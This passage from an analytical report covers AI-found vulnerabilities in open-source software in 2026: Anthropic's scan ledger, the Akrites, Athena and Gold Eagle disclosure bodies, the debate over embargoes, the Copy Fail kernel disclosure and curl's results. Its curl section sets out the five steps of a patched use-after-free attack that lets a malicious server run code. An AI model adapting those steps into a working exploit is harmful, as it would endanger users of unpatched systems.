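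*Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that penetration testers assessed 97 findings from an early version of the scans, across 48 projects. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known problems or other findings, and one was invalid. A maintainer reading reports of that quality would waste very little time on false alarms, though about one report in nine would contain nothing new. The test covered only findings that the model had rated high or critical, and Anthropic acknowledges that reports can overstate severity or be wrong about what a project is meant to protect against.

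Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation called the AI reports from 18 months earlier "appalling", but he found Anthropic's recent ones, including raw model output, as good as human reports and sometimes better.

The 90-day deadline for publication does not apply to findings that no human has checked. This is fair to maintainers, who would otherwise have to work against a deadline on an unexamined claim. If Anthropic later confirms a finding through its usual process, the 90 days may start when it tells the maintainer.

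OSS Scanner moves triage from Anthropic to the project, which suits a team with time to spare. Anthropic says the service is for projects that already keep up with confirmed serious reports. A project that is already behind still has to wait for Anthropic's reviewers. OSS Scanner also doesn't stop another company from scanning the same code and reporting the same flaws, which only a channel shared between companies could do.

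### Akrites, Athena and Gold Eagle

Three shared bodies appeared within about a month in the summer of 2026. The Linux Foundation announced Akrites on 25 June with about 20 founders, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Akrites is centered on a shared security incident response team that deals with maintainers on behalf of all members. InfoQ's *Linux Foundation Launches Akrites to Protect Critical Open Source Software* distinguishes Akrites, which handles individual flaws before they become public, from OpenSSF, which develops security standards and tools.

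Athena began slightly earlier, in mid-June. Two banks, BNY and JPMorganChase, had used advanced models to look for flaws in open-source packages and found more than they could fix. They went to Chainguard, which sells hardened versions of such packages, and Chainguard formed a coalition to address the problem.

Gold Eagle is the US government's shared disclosure channel. Executive Order 14409 called for a clearinghouse to coordinate scanning, confirm flaws, and prioritise and distribute patches. According to the law firm Steptoe, the officials responsible are the secretaries of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security, the National Cyber Director, and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle on 14 July and said it was already receiving reports.

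Gold Eagle discloses flaws through VINCE, a platform where finders, software makers and coordinators can discuss a flaw privately. Carnegie Mellon University developed VINCE in 2020, and CISA already used it for ordinary disclosure. Poireault (2026) reported in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* that Akrites also chose VINCE as the basis for its platform.

| | Akrites | Athena | Gold Eagle |
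|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | AI-assisted reports on open-source software, through a platform based on VINCE | Members' findings, through an encrypted portal | AI-found flaws from companies, infrastructure operators and government |
| Who sees unpatched flaws | The shared response team and the affected maintainers | Chainguard, plus security partners who get a private feed | Participating agencies, engineers from government and industry, and affected software makers |
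| Who writes fixes | Maintainers with the team's help, or the team alone if a critical package has no active maintainer | Chainguard, which then works with Akrites to get fixes into the original project | A team of government and industry engineers |
| Funding | Membership fees, one to ten engineers from each member, and seed money from Alpha-Omega | Chainguard runs it, with members contributing findings and protections | Existing federal resources |
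| Legal standing | Non-profit project with no power to compel anyone | Company-led coalition with no power to compel anyone | Section 2(d) of the executive order; participation is voluntary |

Athena has published the most results, though all the figures come from Chainguard. At launch, it had processed more than 20,000 findings and produced 2,000 patches across 500 projects, according to Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches*. Three weeks later, Chainguard (2026) put the total at over 40,000 findings, 42% of them high or critical. Its website later listed 21,175 "validated zero days". If these were drawn from the same findings, at most about half of the findings were validated, and the total would be a poor measure of what Athena has achieved.

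Akrites had received thousands of reports by August, before its platform was running. Robinson planned a security audit and a trial with real and synthetic data, then a launch in September. Gold Eagle has given no comparable figures. Neither body appears to have published a count of flaws fixed, so the case for them still rests mostly on their design.

Some practitioners doubt that the design addresses the right problem. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* that coordination does not create the engineers or maintenance windows needed to install fixes. He is right about installation, since none of the three bodies can install fixes for a hospital. But Akrites does bring in engineers. If each of its roughly 20 founders supplied one to ten, it would have about 20 to 200, which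 could noticeably help projects with only a few volunteers.

### A store worth stealing

A body that collects unpatched flaws from many finders holds information that attackers want. *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can't Afford To Botch* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, warns that Gold Eagle will become a high-value target and calls for strict access controls and constant monitoring. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that, at launch, officials were still building a way to distribute information about flaws without leaks.

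Supporters can answer that details of the flaws are already in many places, including the inboxes of every company that scans the code, and that some of those companies protect them badly. Anthropic alone has many. By 2 November, its outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reports had reached maintainers by that route. Some of the rest were duplicates or unlikely to be fixed, but many were real flaws that had yet to be reported.

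Spreading flaws across many finders limits how many an intruder can steal at once, so a shared body needs better security than any single finder. Faster repair would help protect the body as well as the software, because the body would hold fewer flaws. If it takes in 1,000 flaws a month and keeps each for three months, it has about 3,000 at any time. Repairing them in one month would reduce that to about 1,000. Those who reject embargoes altogether think that secrecy no longer works for flaws that AI can find.

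Using VINCE for both Akrites and Gold Eagle creates a smaller version of the Log4j problem, since a flaw in the shared code could expose both. Akrites plans to publish its platform's code, which would let outsiders look for such flaws.

### Protection for members first

Athena gives its members fixed versions of vulnerable packages 30 days before disclosure. Member banks can protect themselves while a hospital outside the coalition unknowingly runs the vulnerable version. Like any patch, the private fix can also reveal the flaw, and each new member makes a leak slightly more likely.

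Chainguard's *The industry coalition to protect open source software from AI attacks* describes how security and network companies in the coalition, such as Cloudflare and Akamai, learn of flaws early and use the information to block attacks on their customers. A hospital, or a rural water plant with one IT employee, could benefit without installing anything, which is an advantage over a patch. But this helps only those companies' customers, and only against attacks that the companies can recognise.

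A month's lead for members might be reasonable, since they supply the findings, someone has to try a patch first, and everyone later gets the fixes free. But the actual lead may have been much longer. Chainguard had 2,000 patches at launch in mid-June and expected the first disclosures in about a month, but they didn't begin until 28 September. If members received those patches at launch, they were protected for over three months before outsiders learned of the flaws.

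Chainguard also has a commercial reason to keep early access valuable, since it sells patched packages. In *Expanding Athena*, Chainguard points out that it does not run Akrites, and that this keeps the final fix neutral. That helps, but Chainguard still controls the period before it hands a flaw over. The arrangement would be easier to trust if that period had a fixed limit, starting on the day members got the patch, and if published dates showed whether Athena had kept to it.

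### Trust in the holder

Companies may hesitate to tell the US government about flaws in their own products, for fear of lawsuits, regulators or bad publicity. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to remove some of these fears. It protects companies from liability and antitrust claims when they share threat information with the government or each other. It was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and a White House official warned that without renewal Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged".

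The law firm Wiley Rein, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), suggests that contracts with participants could provide some protection if the Act lapsed. Because a contract binds only those who sign it, it could keep a report confidential but could not stop an outsider from suing. The Act also covers sharing between private companies, so members of Akrites and Athena have a stake in its renewal too.

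Foreign researchers might reasonably have a different worry, that the NSA would use a flaw before passing it on. The agency breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, and its director helps oversee the clearinghouse. The White House did not rule out such use in its announcement. A public rule against using submitted flaws for attacks would help, though outsiders could not easily check that the agencies obeyed it.

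Gold Eagle is voluntary, and researchers can report to the maintainer or to Akrites instead. But the Linux Foundation says Akrites will coordinate with government efforts, so a researcher who wants to keep a report from US agencies would need to know what Akrites passes on.

Some maintainers distrust Akrites as well. On a security mailing list in July, one programmer repeated a rumour that it would take over any project that fixed its software too slowly. Wheeler (2026), who works for the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied in *Re: Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* that Akrites would step in only where a critical package has no active maintainer. He did not say who decides that a maintainer is inactive, which matters because a volunteer who takes two months to answer an email may still care about the project.

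### Too many single channels

At least five private initiatives to handle the flood of reports appeared within two months, and then the government added its own. The private ones include Akrites, Athena, and Lightwell, which comes from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat. Lightwell had fixed over 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries by October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. JPMorganChase takes part in Akrites, Athena and Lightwell, so it has three places to report a flaw, as well as the maintainer.

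Some of this overlap is useful. Maintainers usually repair the latest version of their software, but banks often run old versions that they can't easily replace. Few volunteers would want to fix old versions. Lightwell's paying customers can ask for a fix to the exact version they use, and Chainguard handles flaws that exist only in older versions.

The bodies say Akrites serves the others as a common channel for flaws in current versions. Athena passes its findings to Akrites, and Red Hat is a founding member of Akrites. This could work if every large finder sends its reports through the same channel, but Anthropic, which also helped found Akrites, still reports directly to maintainers.

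Organizations that handle reports separately can't easily spot duplicates without showing each other the unpatched flaws they know about. Comparing commitment hashes doesn't help, because two reports of the same flaw in different words produce different hashes. Someone has to read both reports, and without a shared channel that receives both, the maintainer has to do it.

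## The case against embargoes on flaws found by AI

Akrites, Athena and Gold Eagle all try to keep a flaw secret until a fix exists. Many open-source maintainers now think this is a mistake when AI found the flaw. If a widely available model can find it, an attacker using that model can too, and the work of keeping it secret only delays the repair.

Maintainers debated embargoes on flaws found by AI in April and May 2026 on oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for OpenStack, which companies use to run their own clouds, started the discussion with *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026). (LLMs, or large language models, are AIs such as Claude and GPT.) He was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any flaw reported by someone using an LLM, and to stop handling such flaws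 in secret.

### What secrecy costs

Stanley's projects keep a flaw secret for 90 days at most. Even so, he wrote, his team was handling so many private reports that embargoes were being broken by accident before distributors had enough warning. Distributors, such as Red Hat and SUSE, package open-source software and supply it to users. Keeping a report private also leaves the work to a few overworked people when the whole community could help.

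Many of his developers also relied on AI services to write fixes, and resisted being told not to use them for secret flaws. Stanley worried that the services would train on what developers typed and later reveal it to other users. Colleagues replied that some business licences forbid such training, and that new data takes about six months to reach a public model, which is longer than the embargo. If they are right, the case against embargoes depends mainly on the risk that attackers will find the flaws themselves.

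Another colleague objected that LLMs are slow and expensive, so saying that anyone can find a flaw with an LLM is like saying that anyone with enough time and money can find any flaw. But CNCF reports that its maintainers found flaws using simple prompts and models that anyone can buy, so the cost probably wouldn't stop a serious criminal.

Willy Tarreau, a longtime Linux developer, went further than Stanley and said that "embargoes now play against security". He already publishes fixes as soon as he can, leaving unneeded details out of the public notes that accompany the code. He argues that users stay exposed while maintainers wait, because anyone might happen to find the same problem.

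### When an embargo helps

An embargo is worth having if attackers are unlikely to find the flaw before the fix is ready. If the chance that some attacker independently finds it on any given day is *p*, the chance that at least one finds it during an embargo of *n* days is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Over 60 days, a daily chance of 0.02% gives a total of 1.2%, and a daily chance of 2% gives 70%.

The alternative is to work on the fix in public, which reveals the flaw to every attacker at once but may produce a fix sooner. Suppose a public fix takes seven days. The table compares the average number of days when at least one attacker knows about the flaw and there is no fix. All inputs are illustrative.

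| Approach | Daily chance of 0.02% | Daily chance of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 60-day embargo | 0.4 days | 26 days |
| 7-day embargo | Less than 0.01 days | 0.5 days |
| Public repair in 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |

The 60-day embargo is much better than public repair at the low rediscovery rate and much worse at the high one. The two are equal when the daily chance of rediscovery is about 0.4%. A seven-day embargo is better than both if maintainers can fix the flaw as quickly in secret as in public. The maintainers' argument therefore holds against long embargoes if rediscovery is common, but rejecting short ones also requires showing that secrecy slows the repair. Jacob Bachmeyer, another participant in the debate, claimed that it does.

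The table counts all exposed days as equally bad, which favours public repair. An attacker who finds a flaw alone may use it sparingly to avoid revealing it, while publication makes it known to thousands of attackers. If a day of public exposure does four times as much damage as a day of secret exposure, the 60-day embargo leads to slightly less damage overall, even at the high rate.

### How often people find the same flaw

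Before AI was used to find flaws, researchers studied rediscovery because governments were keeping zero-days for spying. Keeping a flaw secret leaves a government's own citizens exposed, and the danger grows if other people are likely to find the same flaw.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile of such flaws within a year. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used records of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and found that 15% to 20% had at least two independent finders within a year. For Android, the share was 13.9% within 60 days.

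RAND's figure is about 0.016% a day, close to the low rate in the example. The Android figure is about 0.25% a day, still below the break-even point. The studies probably differ because they counted different things. RAND started from exploits that someone was keeping secret and looked for public disclosures, so it would have missed a second group that also kept the flaw secret. Herr and his colleagues counted reports to software makers, so they mostly measured how often honest researchers found the same flaw.

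In 2026, maintainers began to see duplicate reports much sooner. Clemens Lang of Red Hat wrote that several independent groups using LLMs were reporting the same flaw during its embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, saw this happen within the few days it took to get a fix into the kernel. Douglas Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that perhaps a third of its valid security bugs were reported more than once. If all the repeats came within 60 days, the daily rate would be about 0.7%, above the break-even point. But Bagnall gave no time period, and his figure was a rough impression.

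These duplicates came from people who reported what they found. Attackers don't report, so nobody knows how many were running the same searches. Bachmeyer thinks this uncertainty is a reason to act quickly, because one attacker with a similar model is enough to cause harm. That is a reasonable precaution for a flaw with several finders, but it is less convincing for the two thirds of Samba's valid bugs that only one person reported.

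The company ROI AI had sent about a dozen reports to one project, and none had come back as a duplicate. It saw little evidence of duplicates and thought people were exaggerating the problem. Bachmeyer replied that many projects have stopped answering bad AI-generated reports, so the lack of a reply is weak evidence that a report wasn't a duplicate. ROI AI's sample is also much smaller than the hundreds or thousands of reports that the kernel developers had handled.

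The argument also depends on which model found the flaw. Bachmeyer limits his rule to public LLMs, since an attacker can use those too. Other people are less likely to find a flaw that only a restricted model can find. Tarreau doubts that this matters much, because a determined attacker can run a small model repeatedly. But Mozilla's results with Mythos Preview suggest that weaker models miss many flaws. If so, gated access makes embargoes more useful, at least until attackers get a comparable model.

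### The Linux kernel's rule

The Linux kernel developers adopted the argument as policy in May. Linus Torvalds wrote that AI-detected bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great but they're making the security* (2026). Secrecy also contributed to the duplicate reports he complained about, because reporters can't see what others have sent to a private list.

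As of September, the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page says that anyone who identifies a bug with AI assistance "must treat it as public". It explains that, in the security team's experience, several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Reporters post the bug publicly but hold back the code that triggers it, which maintainers can request in private. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* credits Tarreau with writing the rule, which arrived with Linux 7.1.

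Earlier kernel documentation already allowed public reports of flaws that anyone could find with a widely available scanner. The rule extends this principle by treating all use of AI as similar to running such a scanner, whichever model the finder used. As written, it would apply even to the previously unknown kernel flaws that OpenAI reported exploiting with GPT-6 Cyber, which only approved customers can use.

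Kernel developers release fixes for public bugs immediately. For other bugs, they may hold a finished fix for up to seven days if the reporter or an affected party asks, or 14 days in exceptional cases. The only valid reason for the delay is to let people test the fix and coordinate a large release.

Reporters who are unsure whether a bug is serious enough for the private security list should still report it privately. Tarreau himself wanted to rework the guidance because its advice on choosing between public and private reporting was spread over several sections.

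### Copy Fail

The Copy Fail disclosure showed what can go wrong when a fix is public but nobody tells the distributors. The flaw let someone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine take full control of it. The security company Theori reported the flaw to the kernel's security team on 23 March, and the fix entered the main kernel code on 1 April, according to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026). The flaw received a CVE number on 22 April and Theori announced it on 29 April. A reliable exploit was public within a day of the announcement.

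CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, warned in its advisory *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel (“Copy Fail”)* (2026) that no distributor had yet shipped a fixed kernel. The flaw affected every mainstream distribution with a kernel built since 2017. CERT-EU told organisations to apply a temporary protection at once, starting with machines that run Kubernetes.

Theori said in an undated announcement that major operating system vendors were distributing emergency updates. Its statement and CERT-EU's could both be true if Theori wrote later, but anyone who tried to update on the first day would have found no fixed package.

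Theori's chief executive, Brian Pak, said the company had given the kernel team a working exploit with its report and only later learned that the team doesn't automatically pass such details to distributors. Sam James, a developer at the Linux distributor Gentoo, relayed Pak's account to the mailing list. In *How the CopyFail disclosure went sideways* (Wilson, 2026), a podcast interview with Pak and his colleague Andrew Wesie, the presenter's summary is that "mistakes were made and lessons learned".

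The kernel developers thought they had followed their usual process. Kroah-Hartman said the security team's job ends once a fix is in the main kernel, and that the team makes no announcements. It had worked this way most of the time since 2005. He also argued that such reports arrive constantly, and that this one looked special only after Theori published its exploit to show off its AI tool.

James asked whether the kernel developers were "honestly proud of how this went". He suggested that fuller notes with each fix would have helped distributors see which were urgent. Kroah-Hartman answered that the number of reports made this difficult. A commenter, marshray (2026), also defended the process. He estimated that the kernel receives about 488 CVEs a month and said there was little reason to think this one stood out, since an attacker already needed access to the machine.

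Copy Fail is weak evidence against embargoes because the fix was public for four weeks before the announcement. A skilled attacker could have studied the code change during that time, while distributors didn't know they needed it urgently. Under the kernel's guidance, Theori could have contacted the distributors' private list once maintainers had accepted the fix. A short, coordinated embargo at that point would have given distributors time to prepare packages.

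The case also shows a weakness in Tarreau's practice of leaving details out of his notes. Yves-Alexis Perez complained that it hides security fixes from distributors and users. They can't examine every change in every project, while an attacker needs to recognise only one important change.

### Those who can't patch in a day

Distributors have to adapt a fix to every version they support, test it and build packages. Their customers then need time to install the update. A hospital can't restart the machines that monitor its patients whenever a new kernel appears, and a factory may have to wait for a planned shutdown.

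Old equipment is even harder to patch. Schneier (2026) published the abstract of an article by the cybersecurity policy expert Melissa Hathaway in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*. Hathaway warned about unsupported systems and called for governments, software companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate disclosure and patching. A commenter on the page who had developed medical equipment recalled waiting up to a year for an approvals laboratory. His experience dates from the last century, but it shows why a manufacturer can't always ship a patch as soon as the code is ready.

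Bagnall argued on the mailing list for continuing to coordinate fixes, because AI makes it easier to write an exploit from a patch or an announcement, and so more important for everyone to patch at the same time. Simultaneous patching matters most against opportunistic attackers with little skill. A capable state hacking group may find the flaw itself, but a petty criminal often can't until someone publishes its location. Holding back the code that triggers the bug, as the kernel developers ask, helps less if a criminal's model can write that code from the public report.

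Small projects have another reason for secrecy. Lucas Holt pointed out that just because someone could find a flaw with an LLM doesn't mean anyone is looking for it. Many people scan popular projects, but nobody else may be examining a small one until a public report draws attention to it. Holt expected only a few days' notice, not 90.

Publishing reports may also discourage people from sending them, and others can't fix an unreported flaw unless they find it themselves. ROI AI said that it would not have reported a serious OpenStack flaw if it had known that the project would make the report public. ROI AI looks for flaws commercially, so it may care about this more than most finders do.

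These are good reasons to give distributors time, but an embargo gives hospitals and factories less direct help. They are rarely told about the flaw in advance, and most can't start installing a patch until it is public. A hospital that needs three months to install a patch after release will still need three months even if maintainers have spent 60 days preparing it. The hospital does benefit from having a tested package available when the flaw becomes public, which did not happen with Copy Fail. If the flaw is in an unsupported product, a patch may never arrive, and the hospital has to disconnect or replace the machine.

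### Shorter secrets and earlier warnings

Few people in the debate wanted to publish every flaw immediately or to keep every flaw secret for 90 days. Stanley himself decided to keep reminding colleagues, for the time being, to avoid unnecessary embargoes.

One compromise is a short embargo that starts when the fix is ready, as the kernel's does. The distributors' private list also limits embargoes, to 14 days, but counts from the first message, whether or not a fix exists. A SUSE employee, commenting on LWN's *Kernel security reporting for distributions* (2023), complained that this limit led people to share information elsewhere first and tell the list only once the flaw was solved and widely known. A limit that is too short for the work can therefore lead people to share the secret through less orderly channels. Starting the embargo when the fix is ready avoids that problem but does not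 limit how long the fix may take.

The rules could also vary with the severity of the flaw and with how people use the software. Bagnall noted that some engineers seem to plan OpenStack upgrades full time, while their own workstations update smaller programs automatically. A few days' secrecy makes more sense for a serious flaw in OpenStack than for a minor flaw in a program that updates itself.

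Maintainers could use duplicate reports to decide the remaining cases. Bachmeyer suggested that they drop the embargo after a second report, treating it as a sign that the flaw is easy to find. This would keep the benefit of secrecy for flaws that only one finder has noticed. It would work better if reports came through a shared channel such as Akrites, where someone would notice the second one quickly. A project could still ask the second finder to stay quiet for a few days if a fix was nearly ready.

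In July 2025, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days in widely used software, began a trial of warning the public early about flaws it reports. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces which company or project received the report, which product the flaw affects, when it sent the report and when its 90-day deadline expires. It keeps the technical details private. The aim is to get distributors and other companies that build on the product to watch for the fix and pass it on sooner.

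A warning like this might have helped with Copy Fail, but "a flaw in the Linux kernel" is not very useful to a distributor that sees hundreds of kernel CVEs every month. For a small program, an equally vague notice could reveal too much, since an attacker could have a model search the whole program until it found a flaw.

A private message sent when the fix is ready would be more useful to distributors and reveal less to attackers. Dan Carpenter, then at Oracle, wished in 2022 for a way to tell maintainers privately, "You may want to pick up a patch." Someone would have to decide who receives these messages, and any recipient could leak them. The kernel's security team does not send them. When Perez asked for a heads-up, Kroah-Hartman replied that he expected the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to require projects to report their security fixes from the end of 2027.

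## Whether reported flaws are fixed and the fixes installed

Early access, shared channels and embargoes are meant to get flaws fixed before attackers use them. Anthropic publishes figures on what happens to the flaws its models find in open-source software, and its critics have used those figures to call the effort a failure.

### Anthropic's ledger

By 2 November 2026, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software, according to Anthropic. The company's public ledger, which holds a hash for each finding it has reported or plans to report, had 7,349 entries. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, sorted them by status, and Poireault reported the results:

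| Status in the ledger | Entries | Share of the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Reported, not marked as fixed | 4,866 | 66.2% |
| Duplicate | 1,654 | 22.5% |
| Withdrawn | 419 | 5.7% |
| Fixed | 217 | 3.0% |
| Not yet reported | 193 | 2.6% |

Garrity's VulnCheck post, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), gives 1,654 duplicates in the text but 1,670 in a table. The rows add up to 7,349 only if the number is 1,654. Anthropic had not updated the ledger again by 21 November.

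The 217 fixes are 0.57% of the 37,966 findings, a rate that Garrity thought looked like "a staggering failure". The ledger had gained only 15 fixes since early September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings. Garrity had also tracked 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all CVEs published in 2026, and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and their exploitation, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can check its counts against the ledger.

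The 0.57% figure is a poor measure of repair because most of the 37,966 are unchecked candidates that maintainers have never seen. A fairer figure is 4.3%, which is the 217 fixed flaws as a share of the 5,083 in the ledger that maintainers know about, including the fixed ones.

Even 4.3% is probably too low. Anthropic's dashboard, a separate summary of the same work, counts 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, or 12.4%. Anthropic's 45-day wait after a patch before showing the fix in the ledger doesn't fully explain the gap. Garrity (2026) pointed out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard already listed 421 patches in early September. The 45 days had passed for all of those by November, but the ledger still showed only 217. Batch updates don't explain the gap either, since Anthropic updated its figures in both October and November. Anthropic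 may have extended many of the waits, or be using a narrower definition of "fixed" in the ledger.

The figures changed as follows over the year:

| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,300 (from the ledger) | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

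If the dashboard is right, maintainers patched three or four flaws a day from May to September and have kept up about the same pace since. But Anthropic has sent them more than 40 reports a day since September, so Garrity is right that the gap between reported and patched flaws is widening, even on Anthropic's more favourable count. At the current pace, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the remaining 4,458 reported flaws, though some will turn out not to need a patch.

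Over half of the reports were less than three months old in November, so a low overall patch rate is unsurprising. The reports sent by 22 May are a better test. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 reports, about 60% of the reports would still have been unpatched after five months. If a fifth of these early reports were duplicates, the unpatched share would be about half.

None of these figures include the fixes that Glasswing partners made in their own products, such as Mozilla's 271 in Firefox.

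### Where the duplicates came from

The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to over 1,600 in November. Garrity took the rise as confirmation of his earlier warning that the longer Anthropic held findings back, the more likely others were to find and fix the flaws first.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. If the flaw was already known from elsewhere, Anthropic marks the entry as withdrawn, a label it also uses for findings it has retracted and entries it has replaced after editing. Most of the duplicates therefore came from Claude finding the same bug more than once. However, in September, Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

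By early October, Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for everything the model found, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026). By 2 November it counted 3,225 reports sent without outside review, because it had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. The drop of roughly 1,700 is close to the number of new duplicates. Maintainers had probably already received most of these duplicates and had to work out for themselves which reports described the same bug.

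Anthropic could probably have caught many of these duplicates before sending them. Trail of Bits, a security company that has handled large numbers of AI findings, considers removing duplicates the easiest part of triage to automate. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports that even simple AI tools do this well by comparing each new report with the open ones, especially if they look at which lines of code are affected.

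### Two exploited flaws

One of the two exploited flaws was in Ghost, a program for running blogs and newsletters. It let anyone read a site's database without logging in. Garrity treats the low total as a sign that Anthropic's findings are of little use to attackers.

Some evidence supports that view. Of the findings in the September ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Claude's severity ratings are clearly too high. But if about half of those flaws really were high or critical, many could have done serious damage.

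A successful programme would also result in few attacks, because finding flaws early lets owners repair them before anyone exploits them. Attackers may have exploited some flaws without anyone noticing, and they have had little time to use the most recent ones. Separating these explanations would require comparing flaws of similar severity that owners patched quickly with ones they patched slowly. If attackers rarely used either kind, Garrity would probably be right.

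### curl's experience

Outside security firms confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 Claude findings they reviewed (94.2%). The maintainers of curl confirmed only 11% of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic's OSS Scanner reported to them.

curl is a free tool for transferring data over the internet, and many other programs use its library, libcurl. The project joined OSS Scanner at the end of October. On 5 November it received an email with 45 suspected vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. By 9 November, the maintainers had published 34 of the 45 reports. They had rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine. Garrity cited these interim numbers as a reason to doubt the 94.2%.

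Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, later published the final results. According to Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, they were:

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong: the proposed patch would have created the flaw it warned about | 1 |

On these numbers, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, close to Anthropic's reported 94.2%. The outside firms mainly check whether a bug is real. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive even if it is a duplicate, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because attackers can't normally reach the code. curl's maintainers, by contrast, asked whether the bug could hurt a user. Stenberg describes AI models combining libcurl options in sequences that no real program is likely to use. In other cases the problem occurs every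 time, so any developer who wrote a program that triggered it would notice at once.

The two groups also reviewed different kinds of findings. Anthropic prioritizes high and critical flaws when it sends findings to the firms, whereas the scanner rated 44 of the 45 curl findings low and one medium. curl had also recently become stricter about what it calls a low-severity vulnerability. The 11% is therefore a poor guide to Anthropic's other reports. Nor can a maintainer tell from the 94.2% how many reports will matter for security. Duplicates count as true, so an increase in them can't lower the rate. This answers Garrity's question about how the rate could rise from 90.8% while duplicates increased.

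Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Made-up reports, which used to plague curl, have practically disappeared since the spring. Reports are now usually accurate, but there are far more of them, and each is hundreds of lines long. Some of the scanner's proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through the report and write the fix. When Stenberg published the results, 11 of the 41 real problems had yet to be fixed. He said curl could reasonably reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

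Yet OSS Scanner had also found one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. An Anthropic researcher, Luna Tong, used it to find a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer that was uploading a file to it. The attack would go as follows:

1. The server pauses the upload, sends part of a reply and cancels the transfer, but keeps the connection open.
2. The program frees the memory that held the details of the transfer, but curl keeps a pointer to that memory.
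3. As curl shuts down, it sends the server a request that reveals where things are in the computer's memory.
4. The server's answer lands in the freed memory, where curl expects to find its own instructions.
5. curl follows the old pointer and runs what the server sent.

An attack works only if the upload is about the right size and the memory is laid out in a particular way, which varies between systems, so a crash is much more likely than a successful attack. The maintainers therefore rated the flaw high rather than critical. They still brought their next release forward by a few weeks, to 14 October, and fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities in the same version, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026).

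Counting fixes hides this difference because every fix counts equally. One repair in October probably did more for curl's users than all the fixes for the 45 later reports. If other maintainers also fix the worst flaws first, a low overall repair rate is less alarming than it looks. Separate repair rates for each level of severity, as judged by maintainers, would show whether they do.

curl's record is also a warning about scans that find very little. In May, an earlier test with Mythos found only one low-severity vulnerability. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that some people in the industry credited curl's strong security. But the October release alone fixed 22 vulnerabilities, and by November the project had confirmed 81 since the start of the year. Some of the 22 may have been introduced after May. More likely, the first scan missed most of them.

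The curl project has changed how it takes reports because it receives so many. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report low and medium flaws publicly, and has kept only high and critical ones private. Its rule depends on how much harm a flaw could do, unlike the Linux kernel's, which depends on whether the finder used AI. Stenberg accepts that attackers will get slightly more time to exploit the minor flaws. He says the key maintainers are overloaded, and he hopes outsiders will help assess reports and check fixes. Public reporting doesn't reduce the work each report takes, so the policy will relieve the maintainers only if outsiders do help.

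### Where reports get stuck

Anthropic said that human review remained its bottleneck, and by November the outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates. In June, when Anthropic had sent out 1,596 reports in about 60 days, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* estimated that the company would need 2.4 years to get through the remaining candidates. The backlog has grown since then. From late May to early November, Claude produced about 90 new candidates a day, while Anthropic sent out about 20 reports a day.

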